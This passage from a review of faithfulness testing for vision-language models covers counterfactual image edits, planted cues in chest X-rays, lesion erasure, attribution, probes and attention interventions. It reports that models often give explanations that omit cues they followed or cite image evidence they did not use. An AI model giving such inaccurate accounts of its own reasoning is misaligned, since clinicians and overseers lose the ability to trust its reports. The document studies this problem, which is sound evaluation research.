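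| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

With one edit per question, the average CCS is the share of questions on which the answer and the explanation both passed. The paper doesn't report the other combinations, but subtraction gives them. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on both the answer and the explanation for about 22% of questions, and for only about 4% it gave a suitable new answer with an explanation that missed the edit. For Llama, these figures were 33% and 16%. So most failures were like the rugby ball case, where the model responded as if nothing had changed.

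The ranking may depend on the judge. For the results in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the concepts and judged the answers. When Qwen3-235B did both jobs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's CCS fell from 0.674 to 0.555, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score under the original judge. The researchers think a stronger language model writes better editing instructions, but a Gemini judge might also favour a Gemini model. They tried Qwen3-235B as the judge only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing the image editor changed the score by 0.03 or less.

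### When an unchanged answer is reasonable

EDCT's original rule assumes that an explanation is faithful only if the cited feature was necessary for the answer, so the judge's instructions treat an unchanged answer as a sign of inconsistency. But pictures often contain more evidence than the answer needs. One sample edit in the instructions replaces a doctor's stethoscope with headphones. A man in a white coat is still quite likely to be a doctor, so a model that had used the stethoscope could reasonably give the same answer without it.

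*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version of the method, which drops the assumption that removing a cited feature should change the answer. If a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windshield, it may still answer "car" after the headlights are removed. The method requires only that the new explanation stop citing the headlights.

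This is fairer, but it makes the test easier to pass. A model could have recognised the car from its outline, cited the headlights because they sounded convincing, and cited the tyres once the headlights were gone. Both explanations would be unfaithful, but the model would still pass. The 2026 paper accepts that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency, not that the explanation reports the model's internal process.

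### Edits that change too much or too little

The judge is given the editing instruction but not the edited picture. If the editor had left the rugby ball oval, the model would have scored 0 for describing it correctly. The 2025 experiments had no automatic check for failed edits like this.

The 2026 version adds a check on each edit. A detector and a segmentation network outline the target object, and a program counts the changed pixels. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. The second limit is loose. If the object fills 5% of the picture, an edit could pass even if the changes outside the object covered more than a quarter of the whole picture. Even so, when two people labelled 128 edits as valid or invalid, the program agreed with one of them on 115 and the other on 122, while the two people agreed with each other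 on 111.

Even a clean edit may test a broader claim than the one in the model's explanation. In another published example, a model dates a street photograph to the 1950s, and its explanation mainly cites the lead car, which looks like a 1949 or 1950 Oldsmobile. The edit replaces every car with one from the late 1990s, and the model answers "1990s" and gets full marks. This is good evidence that the model relied on the cars, but the Oldsmobile in particular may not have mattered.

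The revised benchmark, EDCT-Bench, has 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, with up to two edits each. Average CCS ranged from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model scored better on its answers than on its explanations. On the first edit, for example, Gemma3-27B scored 0.62 for answers and 0.46 for explanations, so it sometimes updated the answer but still cited something the edit had removed. Over five runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score had a standard deviation of 0.036, larger than its lead over the second-best model.

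Two people also scored 100 of the edited cases. They agreed on 88, and the judge matched them on 83 of those 88, so the scoring is reasonably reliable. Comparisons between models are less reliable because the edits depend on each model's own explanations, and some models may get easier edits.

### Causes the explanation leaves out

EDCT edits only what the explanation mentions. Suppose a model decides whether a person is blond partly from the hair and partly from the person's gender, but cites only the hair. When the editor darkens the hair, the answer changes and the explanation passes, because the hair did matter. EDCT never tests whether gender also affected the answer.

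Planted cues can expose omissions like this, and Moll and colleagues used them on chest X-rays. They took 1,000 expert-annotated images, and a board-certified radiologist wrote 32 questions about them. The questions ask whether a finding is present, how severe it is, which side is worse, or where a catheter lies. A program worked out the answers from the annotations.

The researchers then made five kinds of change, as Moll and colleagues set out in their poster:

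- **In the text:** another radiologist's opinion, or a line giving away "the correct answer".
- **In the image:** a heat map, a bounding box, or a black box.

The cues could support the right answer or a wrong one. Each model answered with and without the change, so the researchers knew when an answer had flipped. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, and the open models MedGemma-4B, HealthGPT-M3 and LlamaV-o1.

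A judge model scored the written reasoning on three criteria. Clinical fidelity measures whether the reasoning mentions the observations the answer requires and invents none. Causal attribution measures whether it reports how the change influenced the decision. Confidence calibration measures whether its tone is as confident as its clinical fidelity justifies.

Four board-certified radiologists also scored explanations. The researchers measured how closely the judge's rankings matched theirs using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. All three values were within the range of agreement among the radiologists themselves. For confidence, this is only weak evidence that the judge scores well, because the radiologists hardly agreed with one another, and the researchers treat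 that score as exploratory.

Some open models were as accurate as the Gemini models, but the open models scored only 1.4% on attribution, compared with 25.0% for the Gemini models, which is still low. The gap in clinical fidelity was much smaller, with the Gemini models at 36.1% and the open models at 31.7%. A hospital that compared two equally accurate models on accuracy alone would not learn that one of them almost never reported what had influenced its answers. The three Gemini models all come from one company, so their results are weak evidence about commercial models in general.

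An explanation can also do well on attribution but poorly on fidelity. For example, a model can admit that it followed another radiologist's opinion and still misdescribe the X-ray. Clinicians need to know about both problems, because they can't learn what the image shows from an honest admission.

### Training that raised accuracy and lowered image sensitivity

Training can widen the gap between a model's accuracy and its use of the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026), a Cohere Labs Community study, examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model by rewarding only correct final answers.

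They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained this way on medical text, and one trained on medical images with text. Each version answered 400 questions from four medical benchmarks with the correct image, a grey image, and an image swapped in from another question. Image sensitivity is the share of answers that changed after the swap.

| Version | Accuracy | Image sensitivity |
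| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 56.5% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 50.0% |
| Trained on images with text | 58.8% | 39.8% |

The accuracy gain in the last row amounts to only about nine questions, which could easily be chance. The fall in sensitivity is about 34 questions. If the two versions had answered separate samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 60, so the fall is probably real.

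A model can use the image and still give the same answer after a swap. If the question is whether the liver is normal and both scans show a normal liver, the answer should stay the same. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the model produced the remaining 60.2% of answers without using the image at all. The comparison between versions is more informative because all three were tested on the same swaps.

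The share of answers that were right with the correct image and wrong with the swapped one dropped from 26.8% to 23.2%. The share with the opposite pattern barely changed. About half of the overall fall came from questions the model got wrong with both images, where it had previously switched from one wrong answer to another. So the model lost some useful dependence on the image, though less than the headline figure suggests.

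The clearest case is PMC-VQA, the dataset used for the image training. Accuracy on its questions rose from 50% to 57% with the correct image, but from 29% to 48% with a grey one and from 25% to 44% with a swapped one. The model seems to have learned mostly patterns in the questions and options, like the text-only chest X-ray model in the MIRAGE study.

The researchers also looked for visual claims in the written reasoning, such as a reference to an irregular shape that the question hadn't mentioned. The image-trained version made such claims in 70% of its responses. The answer stayed the same after the swap in 60.9% of those, almost exactly the rate for all its responses. A reader therefore could not have used visual detail to tell which answers depended on the image.

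### What clinical use would require

The swap test replaces the whole image, so it can't show whether an answer depended on a particular lesion. EDCT can target the lesion, but its edits need much stricter checks in medicine. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, set four requirements. The edit must remove the lesion and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Researchers must also make a matching edit elsewhere in the image, in case the model reacts to traces of editing. Specialists must confirm that the finding is gone. Finally, the result must hold on unedited images.

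They erased lesions from 219 images, including X-rays, brain scans and colonoscopy pictures, and asked nine commercial models whether the finding was present. For each image they also made a control edit, which filled a region of the same shape but left the lesion in place. A model "denies" a finding if it answers that it is absent or refers the case to a person. Their main measure is

evidence sensitivity gap = share denied after erasure − share denied after the control edit

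A model that reports 60% of erased lesions and 15% of intact lesions as absent has a gap of 0.45. The gap is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, and for one that reports a finding as absent whenever it detects an edit.

The nine models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of images that showed the lesion. They still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased images. Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, 0.470. None of the models reported a finding when the image was plain grey, so the wording of the question alone didn't cause these reports.

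A radiologist and a gastroenterologist each reviewed images from their own specialty, 36 erasures in total, without knowing which images had been edited. They still saw the finding in 16 of the erasures, so automatic editing isn't enough. The models reported the finding 64.6% of the time on those 16, and some of those reports may have been correct. On the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, the rate was 43.3%, so the models still report erased findings when the failed edits are excluded. These results are interim, and only one specialist judged each kind of image.

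The fourth requirement proved just as important. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased and control-edited images. It reported only 9.6% of erased lesions and was still right on 84.9% of images with a lesion. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from one patient, with a polyp in only one of the frames. It did no better than the model they had started from, so a test that used only edited images would have greatly overrated it.

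These experiments test answers, but testing explanations as well requires comparing the evidence a model cites with evidence known to have affected its answer. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for six open models in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They used a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an editor removed the finding from the X-ray, and kept its answer when the editor changed the background.

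Few correct answers passed both edits. On one set of X-rays, MedGemma-4B answered 57.9% of the questions correctly, and 19.9% passed both edits. The figures for Gemma3-4B were 84.7% and 3.0%. Every question concerned a finding that was present, so a model that tended to say "yes" would be accurate and seldom change its answer. Correct answers would also fail if the erasure was imperfect or if the model relied on evidence outside the marked region, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

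Xiong and colleagues then asked the models to draw a box around the evidence for the surviving answers. On the same set, these boxes overlapped the experts' boxes by an average of 8.2% (100% is a perfect match). The overlap was low partly because the models had to give coordinates. When they named the region and another network outlined it, the overlap rose to 37.6%. But a method that marked very large areas, and so nearly always included the finding, scored 39.2%. Even where the location of some of the deciding evidence was known, the models' own account of it was of little use to a clinician.

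A clinical test would also have to deliberately vary features that no explanation cites, as Moll and colleagues did with their cues. Gurram and colleagues point out that earlier medical image classifiers relied on the hospital an image came from, or on markings on the skin. A model is unlikely to give the hospital as its reason for diagnosing pneumonia, so EDCT would probably never edit it.

Finally, all these scores are averages, but clinicians read one explanation about one patient. EDCT could in principle run on that patient's own image, since it takes its edits from the explanation being tested. A failure would be a reason to look again, although with erasures like those the specialists reviewed, the explanation might have failed because the editor left a lesion behind. Even if the explanation passed, that would not be a reason to trust it, because the model could still have relied on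 something it didn't mention.

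## Checking test results against the model's internal activity

Nearly all the tests so far rely on a model's output. But a model can give the same answer, "four", whether it counts the legs of the dog in a photograph or recalls how many legs dogs usually have. Researchers who have the model's weights can also measure or alter its internal activity as it processes the photograph and answers, then check whether the results support the conclusion they drew from the output.

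### How much of an answer comes from the image

Attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, applied it to four open 7-billion-parameter models. Their measure, MM-SHAP, is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the players are the words and image patches, and the payout is the probability of the model's output. To score each word or patch, the program measures how much the probability changes when that input is restored while some of the others are hidden, then averages the change over many combinations of the others.

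Let Φ_T be the total size of the text contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs, and Φ_I the same for the image. Then

text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

image share = Φ_I / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

When an answer has several tokens, the program averages the contributions over them. To balance the two inputs, it also cuts the image into about as many patches as there are text tokens.

On 100 questions from a standard VQA dataset, the text share was between 85% and 97%. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the models rely heavily on text. However, Shapley values can give the text most of the credit even when the image is essential. If a model can answer only when it has one particular image patch and four particular words, each of the five gets a fifth of the credit, so the text share is 80%.

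The shares are also the same whether the model needs both the image and the question or could answer from either one alone. In both cases, each input gets half the credit. (Neither calculation is in the paper.) An MM-SHAP score therefore can't show whether the model counted the dog's legs or used its prior.

### Comparing an answer with its explanation

CC-SHAP uses the same contributions to compare an answer with the explanation for it. Let C(A) be the list of input contributions to the answer and C(E) the list for the explanation. Then

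CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance between C(A) and C(E)

CC-SHAP is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the word "dog", the word "legs" and the leg patches contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer "four", but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation. CC-SHAP is then 0.21 / 0.46, or about 0.46.

The table shows the results on the VQA questions, with explanations that the models wrote after answering.

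| Model | Accuracy | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation | CC-SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 0.43 |

All four models relied more on the image when explaining an answer than when giving it. Parcalabescu and Frank call this an inconsistency, since the models used the image to justify decisions they had made mostly from the text. That fits the MIRAGE study, in which models described images that would justify their answers. Another possible reason is that explanations tend to include description, and describing a picture takes more visual detail than giving a one-word answer. Measuring the image share for a plain caption of the same picture would help separate these causes.

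*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), an earlier paper on text models by the same researchers, argues that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, and that the same is true of tests that plant cues or corrupt the written reasoning. The paper considers self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, but a model could use the same inputs for its answer and its explanation while processing them quite differently. Whether self-consistency is necessary is also debatable, because a faithful explanation may have to mention things that had little weight in the answer.

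They also ran edit-based tests on three of the models. The results show that such tests can be misleading, because these ones counted new wording as a new answer. On the VQA questions, cutting the reasoning short, replacing it with filler or adding a mistake always changed the answer by this measure, so all three models scored 100% for faithfulness. A harmless paraphrase also changed the answer every time, which gave a score of 0% because a faithful model should have kept its answer.

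On a multiple-choice caption task, where wording doesn't matter, the three damaging edits changed 22% to 40% of answers, and the paraphrase changed 23% to 37%. Every edit changed 36% of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's answers. The content of the edit seems to have made almost no difference, so these answer changes are poor evidence that the models relied on their reasoning.

CC-SHAP avoids such edits, but it took about 25 minutes per question with the LLaVA-NeXT models, while the other tests took about 7. It also has to hide parts of the input, and a model may process an incomplete picture differently from a complete one.

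### Probing for mirages

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. It measures internal activity directly, whereas attribution compares outputs for different inputs. *Mirage Probes* tests whether probes can detect mirage-like responses when the model does have the image.

A response alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so the researchers labeled responses by comparing two runs, one with the image and one without. They called the response with the image "mirage-like" if both runs produced the same answer in similar words. They called it "non-mirage-like" if the model expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer when it didn't have the image. They left out cases where the model answered confidently without the image but gave a different response with it.

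Questions in the two groups could differ in topic or style, and a classifier could use those differences as a shortcut. To reduce this problem, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. They trained their probes on pairs in which one phrasing produced a mirage-like response and the other did not.

The table shows accuracy after training on such pairs. The probes use the main stream of activity that passes from layer to layer, while the word-based classifier uses only the text of the response. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

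| Model | Benchmark | Word-based classifier | Probe, activity with image | Probe, difference between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

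The probes in the fourth column beat the word-based classifier clearly on VQA-RAD but by only a few points in some other cases. The activity therefore contains some information about the label that word counts don't capture, though a better text classifier might find it too. The results in the last column are more impressive but harder to interpret, because those probes use the difference in activity between the two runs, and the run without the image also helped determine the label.

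The label limits what can be concluded. Suppose a model counts the legs when it has the photograph of the dog and answers "four" from its prior when it doesn't. The two responses could be nearly identical, and the first would count as mirage-like even though the model had used the photograph. A probe could predict the label perfectly by detecting that the question is easy to answer from the text. The researchers accept that the label is a "behavioral proxy" and that their evidence is correlational.

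They also suggest that some mirages arise when the model answers from textual patterns, and others when it forms something like a false image internally. Part of their evidence is a score for how much the question raises the log-probability of the right answer, compared with a prompt that only asks "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the VQA-RAD questions gave little help. A false image is therefore a possible explanation for the VQA-RAD results, but the researchers did not find one inside the model, and they present the idea as a hypothesis that needs testing by intervention.

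### Attention heads that supply the usual colour

An intervention changes part of the model's internal activity to test whether the output changes. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used interventions in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* to study what happens when an image contradicts a model's prior. They used pictures from Visual-Counterfact, a dataset of 469 everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked five open models, with 3 to 10 billion parameters, what colour the object in each picture is "here" and what colour it is "usually".

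The models did well on the first question but often answered the second, about the usual colour, with the colour in the picture. Their accuracy on the second question was only 17.7% to 55.7%, compared with above 90% when the picture showed the usual colour. The researchers then kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. For the weakest model, that left at most 83 of the 469 pictures.

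With the picture held fixed, they copied activity from the run for one question into the run for the other, at the position that produces the answer. They did this for whole layers, single attention heads and the other main sublayers. To measure the effect, they used d, the model's raw score for the usual colour minus its score for the colour shown:

restoration = (d after copying − d before copying) / (d in the source run − d before copying)

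Suppose d is 4 in the first run, where the question is about the usual colour, and −6 in the second, where it is about the colour shown. If copying one head from the second run into the first lowers d from 4 to −1, restoration is −5 / −10, or 0.5. That head carries enough information to move d halfway to its value in the second run.

Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a large effect, and most were in the second half of the network. The researchers then silenced the heads that pushed towards the source run's answer, by setting their output to zero. This changed 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the colour shown. Silencing a group of heads with the opposite effect changed at most 19.2% of answers about the usual colour. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models report what they see by default and need these few heads to answer from stored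 knowledge.

The results agree with the obvious reading of the answers. If a model looks at a blue strawberry and answers "red", the answer must come from its prior, and the intervention identifies heads that the model needs to give that answer. The role of these heads is less clear. They might retrieve the usual colour, or they might carry the instruction in the word "usually", without which the model would answer about the colour shown. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate these roles. When they instead chose heads by changing the image and keeping the question fixed, silencing those heads changed up to 40.6% of answers about the colour shown, so the visual route isn't always so robust.

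The pattern was similar on WHOOPS!, a set of pictures that defy common sense, such as a snowplow clearing sand. Across the five models, silencing the heads changed between 38.1% and 59.3% of answers based on prior knowledge, and between 3.7% and 14.3% of answers based on the image. The difference was statistically significant for four of the five models, though each had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

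The results of "Vision by default" are compatible with those of CounterCount, where models often gave the usual count although the question was about the picture. "Vision by default" excluded pictures for which a model gave the usual colour when asked about the colour shown, so it didn't study that kind of error. Colour is also easier to see than an extra leg, because it covers most of the object. Silencing the same heads while a model counts a rabbit's four ears would test whether they cause CounterCount's errors too.

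### Blocking access to the image

Interventions can also show when a model needs the image. In *Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) block attention to the image tokens from a chosen layer onwards, or from a chosen point in the response. Their main task is counting objects of a given colour or shape in simple computer-drawn pictures. They define the visual access boundary as the least access to the image, in layers and generated tokens, that keeps accuracy within 5 percentage points of normal.

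The first version of the paper, from July 2026, found that models could lose access to the image in many of the later layers with little harm. Step-by-step responses were about 50 times as long as direct answers, but the models didn't need access for proportionally longer. On 100 yes-or-no questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-32B needed access only for about the first 32 tokens of its response. The researchers concluded that long reasoning mostly uses visual information the model has already taken in.

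An October revision, retitled *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, separates the question's tokens from the response's. Direct answers lost accuracy when the question's tokens couldn't attend to the image, but hardly any when only the answer's tokens couldn't. Blocking the response's tokens from attending to the image did make step-by-step answers less accurate, but only until the model had written down the details it needed.

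One experiment asked a model a follow-up counting question about a picture. Blocking the image before the model had written the relevant colours lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, while blocking it afterwards had no effect. When the question's tokens had no access to the image either, accuracy fell by 29.0 points with the earlier block and 1.4 points with the later one.

The researchers also swapped the image information that later tokens use for information from a picture with a different correct count. The model's answers shifted towards the other picture's count only if the swap took place before the model had written the colours. Using a picture with the same count lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so the swap didn't simply disrupt the model.

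These results suggest that once the model has written the colours, it counts from its own text, which would make that text a real part of how it reached the answer. They also fit Shi, Yang and colleagues' finding that models often kept their old answer when the image changed partway through the reasoning. But Osaka and colleagues don't claim that writing the colours caused the change, because a model that has written them all is also further into its response and may have settled on an answer. The results also differed somewhat in InternVL3-14B, where the effect of blocking the question's access faded later in the response.

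### When a blocked route makes no difference

A model may have used the image even if blocking the answer's direct access to it changes nothing. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found that the tokens of a request such as "describe the image" store general information about the picture, and that models could write detailed descriptions from these tokens alone. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found two routes by which visual information can reach the final token: directly from the image tokens in later layers, or through the question's tokens.

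An earlier question can carry visual information to a later answer. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) puts several questions about one image in the same prompt and stops the earlier ones from attending to the image. The later question can still attend to the image and to the earlier questions' text, but accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 1.77 points overall. A tester who blocks only one route from the image to the answer can therefore underestimate how much the answer depends on the image, and could wrongly conclude that the model didn't use it.

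### Information that the model fails to use

Probes can be wrong in the opposite way, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. In the July version of their paper, Osaka and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B pictures of a single object and asked about its properties. They also trained probes on the model's internal vectors to predict the same properties, each with four possible values.

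| Property | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 100% | 100% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% |
| Location | 97.1% | 31.2% |
| Angle | 95.4% | 38.3% |
| Size | 89.2% | 28.3% |

The probe recovered an object's location almost every time, while the model did little better than guessing. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) similarly finds that models contain enough visual information to do several perception tasks that they do badly.

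A test that scores only answers would record all these failures as wrong answers. The probe shows that the encoder had registered the location, so the failure must come later. In a further experiment, a smaller model received the properties as text instead of the image, and step-by-step reasoning then improved its counting for every property. The main difficulty was therefore turning the visual information into something the model could reason with.

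Still, the probe had an advantage, since it had learned from 400 labelled pictures and the model had not. It also read vectors at an image position after the last layer, where the answer's tokens can't attend to them. Earlier layers may contain the same information, but only an intervention, such as CounterCount's change to attention, could show that the answer depends on it.

### Interventions on ordinary pictures

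Internal evidence can help even when the model would give the same answer whether it used the image or relied on a prior. With the ordinary photograph of the brown dog, a tester could replace the activity from the leg patches with activity from a photograph of a three-legged dog. If the answer changed to "three", the model must have been using those patches or the information they passed on. Blocking the patches would be less informative, because the model could still answer "four" from its prior.

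Interventions can also show whether a model failed at reading, combining or reporting visual information, and when the image stops affecting the answer. They are less useful for checking a model's explanation. Finding that an answer depends on 20 attention heads doesn't establish that the explanation "I counted the legs" is true, because someone still has to work out what those heads compute.

Outsiders can't run most of these checks on the leading commercial models, because probes and interventions need access to the internal activity. Attribution of the kind Parcalabescu and Frank use needs only output probabilities, so it can work through an interface that provides them. Most of the published probe and intervention figures above come from open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and results vary with size even within this range. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-VL gave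 the usual colour of a recoloured object 17.7% of the time with 3 billion parameters and 55.7% with 7 billion.

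## What the tests establish and what they share

A tester can change the image, the prompt, the written reasoning or the network's internal activity, or grade what the model writes without changing anything. The table compares the seven kinds of test. A "positive result" supports a definite conclusion, which may be a success or a failure for the model. Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private.

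| Test | What the tester alters | What the tester measures | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open | Closed models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the image | Whether the model gets the image | Accuracy with and without it | Right answers without the image: many questions don't need it | Whether the model uses the image when it has one | Yes |
| Changing one fact | One detail of the picture | Whether the answer changes to match | A matching change: the detail affected the answer | How the model answered the original picture | Yes |
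| Planting a cue | A hint in the text or image | Whether the answer follows the cue and the explanation mentions it | A cue followed but not mentioned: the explanation left out a cause | Influences nobody planted | Yes, but often with only a summary of the reasoning |
| Grading the steps | Nothing | Whether each step fits a reference or the image | A high grade: the steps resemble a good solution or describe the image correctly | Whether the steps produced the answer | Yes, with the same limit |
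| Altering the reasoning | A written or drawn step | Whether the answer changes | A change that fits the edit: such a step can affect the answer | Whether the original step was necessary | Drawn steps, yes; written steps, usually no |
| Editing what the explanation cites | The cited feature | Whether the new answer and explanation fit the edit | A mismatch: the cited feature was unnecessary or the new explanation is false, if the edit worked | Causes the explanation never mentions | Yes |
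| Intervening inside the model | Internal activity | Whether the answer changes | A change: the model uses that activity | What the activity computes | Not by outsiders |

These results describe different things. In the MIRAGE study, models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, which is mainly a finding about the questions. CounterCount's drop from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones is a finding about the models, because people had little trouble with the altered pictures. CRYSTAL's step scores reflect both how much a model writes and how well it reasons.

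Failures and passes can also provide different amounts of evidence. An explanation that omits a cue that changed the answer is at least incomplete, and Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models hardly ever named subtle cues in the image. A model that names the cue has shown only that it can report that cue. When a test alters the reasoning, a changed answer is more informative than an unchanged one, so See2Think's results are clearer for the 3D scenes than for the diagrams.

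Several of these studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its results show why one test can't replace another. It scored highest among the open models in the 2025 EDCT experiments. But when Rahimiakbar and colleagues added misleading marks to pictures of polygons, the model followed the marks without mentioning them in 40 of 50 scenes. These results are compatible because EDCT edits only what an explanation cites, so it would not have changed the marks.

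### Different processes, same answers

The most general objection to all the tests that score outputs is that different processes can produce the same outputs. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide written mostly about text models, make this point about accuracy. It also applies to more elaborate scores. Let x₁ to xₙ be everything the tester gives a model M, including edited pictures and altered reasoning. Any score the tester calculates from the outputs has the form

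score = g(M(x₁), M(x₂), …, M(xₙ))

Two models that produce the same outputs for all n inputs get the same score, whatever g is. A lookup table that stored a suitable response for every test item would get full marks.

Two hypothetical models illustrate the problem. The "counting" model always counts the legs it can see. The "glancing" model answers from its prior unless something in the picture looks odd, in which case it counts. Without an image, both answer from the prior. For ordinary pictures, both give the explanation "I counted the legs", which is true only of the counting model.

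The question is always "How many legs does this dog have?" The first three rows are standard test items, and the last two are new ones designed to distinguish between the models.

| Item | Counting model | Glancing model | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photograph | Four | Four | Four |
| No image | Four | Four | None |
| Obvious fifth leg | Five | Five | Five |
| Small three-legged dog in a busy street | Three | Four | Three |
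| Ordinary dog with one leg behind a bush | Three | Four | Four |

The street scene works because anyone who counts the legs can tell that one is missing, but its absence doesn't stand out at a glance. A tester could make a series of such pictures in which the missing leg becomes less noticeable while the other legs stay equally easy to see. The counting model's accuracy would stay about the same across the series, and the glancing model's would fall.

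The counting model gets the bush item wrong, and its mistake shows that it counted. Because the model that didn't count scores higher on this item, a benchmark designer who wanted to reward looking could easily discard it as unfair, even though it is one of the two items that separate the models.

The CounterCount results and Wang and colleagues' experiments with worked examples both suggest that real models do some glancing.

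### What more tests can settle

Adding ordinary photographs on which both models would answer "four" doesn't help tell them apart. Even a thousand leave the odds at 1 to 1. Suppose instead that the counting model would answer "three" on 95% of the street scenes, and the glancing model on 50%, because it sometimes detects the missing leg. Each answer of "three" favours counting by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9 to 1. If the items are independent, five such answers favour it by 1.9⁵, or about 25 to 1.

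However, another explanation can always fit the results, even with new items. A third model might answer from its prior unless it detects a number of legs other than four. It would match the counting model on all five items in the table, but it would have to detect how many legs are visible, which is most of what counting requires. Well-chosen tests therefore narrow the candidates to increasingly similar processes, though never to exactly one. For many purposes the remaining differences won't matter, but they do when someone uses the model on pictures unlike any in the tests.

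Using different kinds of intervention helps more than repeating one, because different kinds tend to go wrong in different ways. An edited picture can contain traces of the editing, and an altered reasoning step can be something the model would never write. If both kinds of test support the same conclusion, neither flaw alone can explain the agreement. But the tests share some sources of error. Many use GPT, Gemini or Claude models as judges, so a mistake common to those judges could affect several benchmarks at once.

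Internal evidence adds constraints, because two models that give the same answers could respond differently when a tester replaces the activity from the leg patches. But a tester can try only a limited number of interventions, so a weaker form of the objection still applies.

### Whether benchmarks should grade the process

Nwadike and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should evaluate the process as well as the answer. Their argument starts from a definition of reasoning as a search. From an input x, the model moves through a series of states:

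s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

The model stops at the first k for which H(x, sₖ) = 1, where H checks whether the model has reached its goal. The choice of each step f and the number of steps both depend on what the model has found so far.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can't run a search of unlimited length while producing a single token. But if it writes down its intermediate results, it can read them back and continue for as long as the problem requires. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that, in an idealised setting, a transformer that writes t tokens can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine t steps. On a hard enough problem, the model must therefore write down some of its intermediate work, so it makes sense to evaluate that text.

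Some researchers want benchmarks to measure whether a model's written reasoning is faithful and whether it is valid. Reasoning is valid if each step is correct and the steps are consistent with each other and the conclusion. These researchers prefer to check validity mechanically, such as by verifying the arithmetic or replaying a tool call, and treat a judge's rating as weaker evidence. By that standard, most of CRYSTAL's scoring is weak, because it relies on similar wording, which doesn't make a step correct.

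The argument is less persuasive for easy visual questions. A model can tell how many legs a dog has without any search. Nwadike and colleagues would call this "comprehension", meaning that the model answers from learned associations, so the answer need not depend on written steps. The experiments fit this distinction. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the reasoning made little difference on simple questions about counts and positions. Corrupted drawings did the most damage in See2Think's crowded 3D scenes, where a question can require several steps. Even on a hard problem, the proof shows only that the model can use its text for the computation, not that a reader will interpret the text the way the model uses it.

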